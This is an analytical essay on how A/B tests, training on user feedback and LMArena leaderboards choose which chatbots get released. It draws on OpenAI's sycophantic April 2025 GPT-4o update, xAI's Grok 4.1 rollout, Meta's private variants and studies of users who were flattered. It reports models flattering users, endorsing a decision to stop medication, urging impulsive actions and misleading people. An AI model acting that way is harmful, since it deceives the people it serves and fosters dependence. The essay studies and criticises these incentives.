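In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, and put Statsig's founder in charge of the technology behind OpenAI's applications. According to the essay, OpenAI also tracks hourly user retention in Codex, its programming assistant, to detect whether a change has made the product worse. This is sensible because a sudden drop in retention probably means that something has broken. It is also safer than ranking candidates by retention, because a developer who only looks for drops has no reason to prefer the candidate with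 the highest figure.

### OpenAI's review before a launch

In its account of May 2025, OpenAI listed the checks that a candidate then went through before launch.

The first item on the list was offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company treats them as a proxy for how useful the model will be to users.

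In the next step, expert testing, experienced model designers who knew the company's Model Spec well spent a good deal of time talking to each new model. OpenAI informally calls these sessions "vibe checks", and they are meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a launch. Most of them concerned direct harm by a malicious user, and others tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but mainly to track progress over time. For its most powerful models, it also tested whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It asked people inside and outside the company to try to make these models misbehave.

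Staff ran the small A/B test last, once they believed a candidate was likely an improvement and had done the safety checks. They looked at clicks, preferences and usage only as totals for the whole group.

The tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch flattery. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but it hadn't yet made this research part of the release process, which had no test for sycophancy. Only the expert testers were likely to notice the problem, and they had no power to stop a release.

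### HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. The engineers wanted a model that was better at science and coding and had more of a vague quality they called intuition. They chose the handful of versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave those to some users in an A/B test.

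Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The tests used for the first cut didn't measure flattery, so the remaining candidates could differ by any amount in how much they flattered users, and no one at the company would have a figure for it.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

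Expert testers had noticed something that seemed wrong with the update, but it had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI later said it had to decide whether to hold the update back purely because of the testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from test users, and has since called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained straight away. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of ChatGPT endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger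 and urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

Users in the A/B test liked a model that the public later ridiculed, for two possible reasons. The people who complained online may not be typical users, and the test averaged over everyone. Test users also saw only their own conversations. After launch, people compared screenshots and found that the model was calling everyone's ideas brilliant, which probably made the praise mean less to them. An A/B test can't reproduce that effect because the candidate model's users are few and scattered.

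Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. These included the previous version, GG, which OpenAI had released in late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, and compared with HH it presumably was. The company kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on using a version that still flattered them.

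GPT-4o stayed available in some form until 13 February 2026. People briefed on the decision to retire it said OpenAI had found its potential for harm hard to contain, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the employees who spoke to the Times agree that test users liked HH and that some staff were uneasy about it, but they disagree about whether staff had identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing because some expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, though some said the model felt slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy.

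Both accounts could be true, since over-the-top praise is a matter of tone, and a tester might use one word for it in a formal review and another in a chat with colleagues. OpenAI also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. If OpenAI's account is right, managers weighed good numbers against a vague feeling. The decision looks worse if the employees are right, because managers then released the model after the responsible team had already named the fault that users would complain about that weekend.

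The accounts also suggest different amounts of selection. OpenAI describes reviewing a single candidate, with the version in service as the only alternative. The employees describe many candidates, narrowed to a handful and then to the one users liked best. User preference can shape the result much more in the second process, because each candidate has to beat the others as well as the existing model, and a habit that users enjoy can decide which one wins.

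### Training, choice and the system prompt

In the April update, the company also changed how it trained the model, so the update does not prove that A/B tests make chatbots flatter people, though it is often cited as proof.

The new training reward used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who examined HH after the rollback also found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. A developer can't choose a flattering candidate unless training has produced one, so the new reward very probably caused a good part of the update's sycophancy.

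The choice may have added to it. The total change in flattery can be split into two parts:

released version − old version = (average candidate − old version) + (released version − average candidate)

The first bracket is the effect of training on the whole batch of candidates, and the second is the effect of picking one of them. Suppose the old version scored 40 points on a test of flattery and five candidates scored 55, 58, 60, 62 and 70, an average of 61. If the company released the candidate that scored 70, training would account for 21 of the 30 extra points and the choice for 9. If it released the one that scored 58, training would still add 21 points, but the choice would subtract 3.

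OpenAI had no such scores when it made its choice. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide when to release a model. Its open questions included who had approved the update and what threshold it had to meet. If OpenAI kept the candidates it rejected, it could still settle the matter by running its newer sycophancy tests on them, HH and GG.

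Users in the A/B test may have come back to HH for reasons other than its flattery, because the same update included changes meant to improve memory and bring in fresher data. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general increase, so these improvements may not be separable from the sycophancy.

The training reward and the test were also not independent. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (The Wall Street Journal) that OpenAI had shifted towards training on one-click feedback from users instead of evaluations by professionals. People involved in the training told them that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that the company turned their choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference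 optimization".

A candidate trained on users' clicks and preferences should do well in a test that measures clicks and preferences. Such a test can confirm that training achieved its aim, but it is a poor check on whether the aim was right. According to the Journal report, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because the model was so successful with users, although some staff had warned that relying too much on the signals could make the model unsafe.

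That decision was itself a form of selection, applied to the training recipe instead of the finished model.

The system prompt is a third possible cause. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's quick fix on the Sunday night supports this explanation, since a new prompt reduced the flattery before the company had replaced the model. If the test users had a different prompt from the one used at launch, the A/B test measured a somewhat different product from the one released.

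### Short-term and long-term feedback

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

The diagnosis is plausible for flattery that people tire of, which longer-term feedback would catch. But training on long-term satisfaction could also reward a model for slower influences on users, such as making them dependent on it for reassurance. After six months, a dependent user may report high satisfaction partly because of the dependence.

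The April case doesn't show how often this happens. HH won on both immediate preference and daily returns, and the training reward favored the same behavior as the test, so HH's immediate appeal could explain the whole result without any slow change in users. Clear evidence that release selection rewards downstream effects would be a candidate like Y in the earlier example, which lost on ratings but won on returns. No public account of the April test gives the two measures separately for each candidate, so it is impossible to tell whether any of HH's rivals did the same.

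### The October target

OpenAI released its next default model, GPT-5, in August 2025. It was less inclined to validate whatever users said, and it pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

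Small changes in behaviour could produce a 5% rise. If the total number of ChatGPT users stays the same, raising the share who open it on a given day from 40% to 42% is enough. An A/B test can easily detect a gain of that size, so a developer with such a target has a reason to choose models by return rate and a way to do it. But the memo set a goal for the product, which Turley could pursue through advertising, new features or a faster app, and the Times report doesn't establish that anyone applied the target when choosing between models.

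OpenAI's own experience linked engagement to the way it trained GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting, says the model got credit for large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In early December 2025, Altman called a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues read this as Altman calling for more of the training data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, in the belief that the company had dealt with the worst of the side effects.

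By February 2026 Altman was telling employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. That figure doesn't show whether changes to the model caused the growth, a question that may now reach the courts. In lawsuits filed on 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general cite the sycophancy of OpenAI's models as evidence that the company set out to increase engagement and build dependency. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares this allegation with earlier claims against social media companies.

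### Grok 4.1's silent rollout

Other companies also test on live users, though few publish details. xAI's announcement *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November 2025. xAI moved a growing share of the real traffic on its website, its mobile apps and the social network X to preliminary builds of Grok 4.1. Throughout the rollout, it ran blind comparisons in which people judged answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred Grok 4.1 to the version then in service 64.78% of the time, and xAI released it on 17 November.

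xAI's test lasted two weeks, but its published result mostly reflects immediate preference, because each comparison records which answer a user liked better at that moment. More comparisons make that estimate more precise, but they give very little information about how the model affected users over that time. The return rate of the same users would have been much more informative, but xAI didn't publish one. A test can measure longer-term effects only if its metric can register something that an earlier answer caused, however long the test runs.

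The 64.78% figure also comes from xAI, which was selling the model and did not report the number of comparisons or how it treated ties. xAI mentions several preliminary builds but does not say how many there were, how they differed, or whether their results decided which one became the final version. If xAI tried many builds and reported the best, part of the 64.78% could be luck.

Unlike OpenAI, xAI used different judges for training and testing. It trained Grok 4.1 for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, using other AI models to score its answers, and then tested it with people. In one of xAI's examples, a user misses their cat. The previous Grok offered brief sympathy and asked for a favourite memory. Grok 4.1 wrote at greater length about the empty spots where the cat used to sleep, and assured the user that they were not alone. Many people would prefer the second reply, and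 it may well be kinder. A blind comparison measures that preference, but not whether the user later felt better or turned to Grok instead of a friend.

xAI made at least as much of a second contest, the public vote on LMArena, where Grok 4.1 had competed under code names and taken the top two places.

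## Arena rankings and the best of many private variants

LMArena lists every unreleased model under a code name, as it did with Grok 4.1. A company can enter several candidates this way, see which one voters like best, and then decide what to release. An arena ranking can therefore act as an outer loop, as an A/B test does, but with different judges and over a much shorter period.

### From votes to a score

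LMArena opened as Chatbot Arena in May 2023 and is now called Arena. In each contest, called a battle, a visitor chats with two unnamed models and can continue the conversation before voting for one of them or for a tie. The site discards the vote if either model reveals its identity.

Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that statisticians also apply to sports results. It gives each model i a strength, βᵢ, and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

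P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Then A would beat B in 60% of battles, B would beat C in 60%, and A would beat C in 69%, even if A and C have never met.

The site estimates the models' strengths from the votes by finding the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. If A has won 600 of 1,000 battles against B, and there are no other models, the best-fitting difference in strength is about 0.4. The site then rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a difference of 0.4 is about 70 points, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of battles. Each score has a margin of error because the number of votes is limited. LMArena accounts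 for these margins when it assigns ranks, so two models with close scores can share a rank.

The calculation relies on a chain of battles linking every model to every other, and on visitors continuing to ask the same sorts of question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens to four models when the questions change. B beat D in 90% of battles on one kind of task but in only 20% on another. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of the first kind and the next 1,000 mostly of the second. When D left halfway through, A and D came out lower in the final order than when all four stayed, and B and C came out higher.

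On the arena site, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Of the 243 models on the leaderboard, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. An arena score therefore depends on who was visiting, what they asked, and which other models were on the site at the time.

### Testing under code names

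In best-of-N selection, a company tests N candidates and keeps the one with the highest measured score. Singh and colleagues suspected companies of doing this on LMArena because the top of the leaderboard changed so quickly. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini version regained the lead a day later. Developing a leading model takes longer than a week, so Google probably had several versions ready.

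To find the hidden models, the researchers ran a program that joined about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025 and asked each model to identify itself. Most did. The program voted only for ties, and LMArena throws out votes from battles in which a model names itself, so the survey should have had little effect on the rankings. The researchers found 64 unreleased models from ten providers and 14 others whose makers they could not identify. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images, for a total of 43. They found no private models from universities.

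Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes rival models. They acknowledge this, and that they began the study after complaining to LMArena in November 2024 that a Cohere model rarely appeared in battles. The count of variants doesn't depend much on their motives, since anyone could have asked the models the same question. But the researchers never saw the private scores, and nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows whether Meta used them to choose what to release.

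A company that tests many variants can gain in two ways. If the variants really differ, it can find the one that voters like most, which changes what the public gets. Even if they don't, some will score higher than others by luck, and the company can publish the highest score without giving the public anything different.

### Two identical models with different scores

Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affects Arena scores by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in March 2025, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

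LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two scores agree within their margins of error. This is correct, because each score could be off by about 20 points either way, and chance typically produces a gap of about 17. But a company with two copies still has an advantage, because it can publish the 1069 and withdraw the 1052, while a company with one copy has to accept whatever score it gets.

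The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Cohere's own tests had rated both as strong finalists, each slightly better on different tasks. On the arena, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them. A 38-point lead means the higher-scoring version would win about 55% of battles against the other. The gap is about twice what chance typically produces, so voters probably did prefer that version, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

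The second result is closer to what a developer faces before a release. Singh and colleagues note that when finalists are similar in quality, a clear lead on an arena can determine which one is released. The choice then depends on the voters' taste.

### How large the gain is

Singh and colleagues also simulated how the best score rises as a company tests more variants. In their revised paper, they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the detailed account. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected best score.

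The gain depends on how widely the variants' scores spread around their average. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and gaining 50 from 20 requires about 27. The simulation can't show which spread is more realistic, or whether either is. In its reply, LMArena likewise called the researchers' choice of spread arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

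LMArena's 11 points must be an estimate of luck alone, because new votes can remove the effect of luck but not a real difference between models. Singh and colleagues' simulation also let the variants differ in true strength, and the gain from that difference lasts. LMArena doesn't deny this gain. It argued that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

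The dispute is mainly about whether the published scores are fair. Both sides accept that private testing helps a company find the variant voters prefer. That is good for users only to the extent that voters' preferences match what users need.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than lower-ranked models. The leaderboard version, which Meta had labelled "Experimental" and optimised for "conversationality", differed slightly from the one they could use.

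LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the statement on his blog. LMArena also published the results of more than 2,000 battles, added the public version to the arena, and changed its policies.

Meta evidently believed that voters would reward a more conversational model, and its second place suggests that it was right. We can't tell from the episode how much of the rank came from style, since Meta may have changed other things as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in the abstract of its conference version, describes one provider that tested 27 private variants and then made one model public in second place. But the model in second place was the customised one, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different one. This wasn't quite a case of release selection, because the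 arena influenced only which model Meta put on the leaderboard.

### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, sets out the site's current rules. Any company may test several variants of a model before release, as capacity allows. Each variant gets its own anonymous label and stays until it has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it. Arena then shares the results privately with the company and removes the model. Once Arena begins testing a public model, however, it won't stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

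Arena now labels the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. LMArena's 2025 plan applied only to companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel, and it required 2,000 new votes. The current rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough. New votes will correct a lucky score, but only after the company has chosen which variant to release. The rules don't require the company to disclose how many other variants it tested or how they scored.

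Another rule deals with the Maverick problem. Arena ranks a model before its release only if the company confirms in writing that the public will get an identical one. The company must then release the model within two weeks of the score. If the public version differs from the ranked one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version.

This makes the ranking less misleading, but it also gives votes more influence over which models people use. Meta could get a high rank with one version and release another. A company that wants a high rank now has to release the version voters liked, with whatever traits made them like it.

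### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Because companies don't disclose how many variants they tried, nobody can simply subtract the luck from a published score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead take a model's published lead over a rival and calculate how many hidden variants the company could have tested before luck became a plausible explanation for that lead.

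The standard error of a model's lead over a rival is the typical size of the chance variation in that lead. If a company tests one model that is exactly as good as the rival, the model has a 5% chance of leading by more than 1.64 standard errors. If it tests 27 such models whose scores vary independently, the chance that at least one will lead by that much is about 75%. To keep the risk of a false claim at 5% with 27 models, the published lead has to exceed about 2.9 standard errors.

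But variants of one model aren't independent. They share a pretrained model, so on a fixed set of questions they get mostly the same ones right. If all 27 variants were identical, they would get the same score, and choosing the best would gain nothing. Yang and Chen found that at the 5% level, with a correlation of 0.5 between each variant's score and the rival's, 27 variants inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. The equivalent number of independent variants is lower when the 27 are more alike. The lead that the company needs is then between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors, compared with about 2.9 if the 27 were independent.

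How alike two variants are depends on which score is compared. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on 1,319 mathematics questions and 14,042 general knowledge questions. With all the questions pooled, the versions' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard that Yang and Chen studied gives each test equal weight, so the shorter mathematics test, whose result is less certain, accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the overall score. The versions were much less alike on mathematics, and their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. An auditor who used 0.90 would greatly underestimate the effect of luck.

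The auditor can't see the hidden variants and so has to assume a correlation. Yang and Chen therefore report how many variants a lead survives under each assumption. For the model in first place on an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed test questions, the lead was 2.61 standard errors. After they allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates, the results were:

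| Lowest correlation between any two hidden variants | Most hidden variants the lead survives |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.707 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena. For the leading model's lead to survive that many variants, the correlation between them would have to be at least 0.849. In every family of public models that Yang and Chen measured on comparable scores, the lowest correlation between any two members was 0.792 or less. Yang and Chen don't claim that the company behind the leading model tested 27 variants, only that the lead wouldn't be convincing if it had.

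Most leads on that leaderboard were too small for hidden testing to matter. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model beats the next-ranked model from a different provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the company had tested only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, which makes the order of the two models little better than chance. The leaderboard can still tell a strong model from a weak one far below it. But a developer choosing between two candidates with such similar scores would be choosing almost at random, so the choice would do little to favour any particular habit.

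The allowance for similar variants depends on them all answering the same questions. On an arena, each variant gets its own visitors and prompts, which is why two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B could score 17 points apart. The luck in the variants' scores is therefore closer to independent, so 27 variants probably count as nearly 27 rather than 5 to 19. Similar variants still give the company fewer real differences to choose from.

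The calculation also assumes that the company chose all its variants before it saw any results. But Arena gives companies conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models, so a company can use the data from one round of testing to train the variants for the next.

### What a vote can reward

Like xAI's blind comparisons, an arena vote records an immediate preference. Suppose someone asks why their sourdough loaf came out flat. One model gives a confident diagnosis of dead yeast. The other gives three possible causes and a question about how warm the kitchen was. The second answer is more likely to lead to a better loaf, but the visitor votes before baking again, so the first will often win because it sounds as if it has solved the problem.

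The same applies to length, neat formatting, a friendly tone and praise. Someone who pastes in their own poem may well vote for the model that praises it. These habits can win votes without changing the visitor in any lasting way, and myopic training on people's preferences would reward them too. Choosing a candidate by arena votes mostly applies the same short-term pressure a second time.

Even so, an answer can have a few quick downstream effects within a battle. The visitor reads both answers together, so one can affect how the other looks. If the first answer is a firm claim that the yeast was dead, the visitor may believe it, see the second model's question about the kitchen as ignorance, and vote against the second model. In a longer conversation, an early answer can also steer the visitor's next question towards something the model handles well.

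Arena's visitors limit how much a flattering tone helps. Singh and colleagues note that many are software developers, who tend to ask puzzles and mathematics problems. A public sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. Flattery is little help with a puzzle whose answer the visitor already knows. Visitors also know they are there to judge, which may make them more critical than someone asking ChatGPT for reassurance. But the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so a battle can't show how a model handles a very long document.

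Statisticians can estimate how much of a score comes from style by adding a term for it to the Bradley-Terry formula, a method called style control. For length, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ − γ(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)))

where Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the lengths of the two answers and γ is the advantage that voters give to extra length. Suppose each extra 100 words is worth 0.1, and a model that typically writes 100 words more than its rivals appears to lead them by 0.15. After the correction its lead is 0.05, or about 9 points instead of 26. The correction can go too far, because some answers are long for good reason and deserve their votes. It also affects a release only if the developer uses the corrected score to choose.

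### After the battle

After a visitor votes, the arena shows a new pair of models in the next battle. Suppose an arena has 100 models that appear equally often, and reading an answer from one chatty model, M, makes a visitor two percentage points more likely to vote for chatty answers from then on. M has only a 2% chance of appearing in the visitor's next battle. Every other chatty model has the same chance, so it gains as much as M does from the visitor's new taste. In an A/B test, the same visitor would see M every time, and M would gain the full two points in each comparison.

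The arena's design has the same effect as context swapping in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where the benefit of each learner's behaviour went to the next learner. M can still gain an advantage over models with a different style, because the visitor's new taste counts against all of them.

Real arenas show some models more often than others. Judging by Singh and colleagues' sample, an unreleased Google model appeared in 34% of battles on one day in January 2025. A visitor who stayed for several battles that day would probably have met it more than once, so any lasting effect it had on the visitor could have influenced later votes on the same model. On 12 March, three of Meta's variants made a total of 59 appearances in the 152 battles sampled. If one of them had given visitors a taste for its style, the other two would often have benefited. Because all three would gain, this wouldn't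 help Meta choose among its variants, but it could raise the whole family above other companies' models.

An arena ranking also doesn't depend on whether visitors come back. The hints in the earlier example would therefore lose a model a few votes on an arena, even though they would win it an A/B test on return visits. Flattery could help a model in both kinds of test.

People's everyday use of chatbots could still influence arena votes over the longer term. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day may come to expect its tone and layout, and may then prefer them when voting between unnamed models. That would help OpenAI's next candidate, as well as any competing model that had learned to write like ChatGPT. There is no evidence of how strong this effect is, and measuring it would require knowing which chatbots each voter uses outside the arena.

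## What user preference and return rates favour

Choosing which model to release by its scores favours an effect on users only if the candidates that cause more of it also score better. For example, if the most flattering of five candidates has the same return rate as the others, a developer who chooses by return rate is no more likely to release it than any other.

Flattery can raise a score in two ways. A user who hears that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may like the answer and click thumbs-up. The same user may then stop asking friends for advice and open the chatbot more often the following week, which counts in the return rate but not in training that rewards only the immediate response. There is good evidence that immediate appeal raises scores, but much less that lasting changes in users do.

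### Being told you are right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how people react to an AI that takes their side in a quarrel. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict, such as leaving someone out of a group, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned one of two versions. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

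In another experiment, 804 people read about a conflict from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the writer and read one AI reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum. The table shows how the people whose side the AI took differed from the people it criticised:

| | One written reply | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
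| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those the AI had criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had sided with.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers told some of the 801 readers that a person had written the reply. Readers trusted the supposed human more, but an agreeable reply swayed them about as much under either label.

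These experiments test users' reactions, and no developer chose or trained a model on the results. They suggest that the agreeable version would win an A/B test decided by ratings. The evidence on whether users would return is weaker, because participants only said what they expected to do, right after a single conversation. It is also unclear whether people rated the AI more highly because it made them surer of themselves or simply because they enjoyed the agreement.

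The gap between real candidates would also be smaller, since no AI company is choosing between a chatbot that approves of everything and one that condemns everything. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version because they found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog article, describes a later experiment in which Hall and Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer, more developed messages and felt they had learned more. The model without special instructions had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

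That fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the Reddit forum had blamed the writer. If ordinary models already agree this much, user preference may matter less for making models more agreeable than for keeping out candidates that disagree more often.

### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

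In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could lead users to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A user might act against their values by sending a breakup message exactly as Claude wrote it, for example. Another model rated each conversation for these risks, after the researchers had checked its ratings against human ones.

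Severe risks were rare in the roughly 1.5 million conversations Anthropic studied from one week of December 2025. It found a severe risk of users forming false beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, of adopting the AI's judgements in 1 in 2,100, and of letting the AI decide their actions in 1 in 6,000.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held across subject areas.

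The ratings changed when the conversation showed signs that the harm had happened. Users who had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative, or acted on its moral judgments, gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. Some wrote that they regretted the message instantly or that it hadn't sounded like them. But users who had come to believe something false gave a thumbs-up more often than average, and most kept believing it.

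A thumbs-up measure may therefore penalise harm that users notice and reward harm that they don't. This study comes closest of any in the field to showing a downstream effect that goes with a higher rating, since the user has already changed by the time they click. But the link is still a correlation, and people who look for confirmation of a theory may be both more likely to be misled and more generous with their ratings. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

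Such conversations are too rare to change a candidate's average much. Suppose they make up 4% of one candidate's rated conversations and 6% of another's, and users give them a thumbs-up 10 percentage points more often than other conversations. The second candidate's share of thumbs-up would then be only 0.2 percentage points higher. With 5,000 ratings for each candidate, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.7 points.

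Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which learns to predict what people prefer and which developers use to score answers during reinforcement learning. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a misleading or overbearing answer, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let the preference model pick the best, which is best-of-N selection applied to single answers. The share of misleading or overbearing answers barely changed as the preference model chose from more answers, so the model neither favoured nor consistently rejected them.

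Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it didn't favour risky conversations as users apparently did. A developer who trains with such a model but then chooses a release by raw thumbs-up ratings could reintroduce a pressure towards risky conversations that training had kept out. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because one came from artificial prompts and the other from ratings of real conversations.

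Among the rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk grew over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. The new models might have been more prone to this, but the rise took several months instead of coming all at once with their release. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't rule out a change in who left ratings or in how freely people discussed their problems.

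### Tests that measured returning

The most direct evidence on return rates comes from Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots that people use for casual conversation. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company's researchers trained a scoring model on signals from users' conversations. For each reply, the chatbot produced several possible answers and the scoring model discarded the weak ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. A 30% rise would take retention from 20% to 26%, for example.

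Unlike the studies of ratings, this one compared versions live, as release selection does, and recorded what people did instead of what they said they would do. It shows that a developer can raise retention substantially by favouring certain answers. But the figures are Chai's own, and they don't show why people returned. The underlying chatbot, GPT-J 6B, was tiny by 2026 standards. It probably produced many dull or confused replies, and filtering those out would bring people back without making anyone dependent.

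To find out whether users had changed, an experimenter could move both groups to the same version at the end of the test. Suppose 54% of one group and 52% of the other had been returning each week. If the gap remains after the switch, it must come from a lasting effect of the earlier versions, such as a habit. If it closes at once, people were responding to the answers they were getting at the time.

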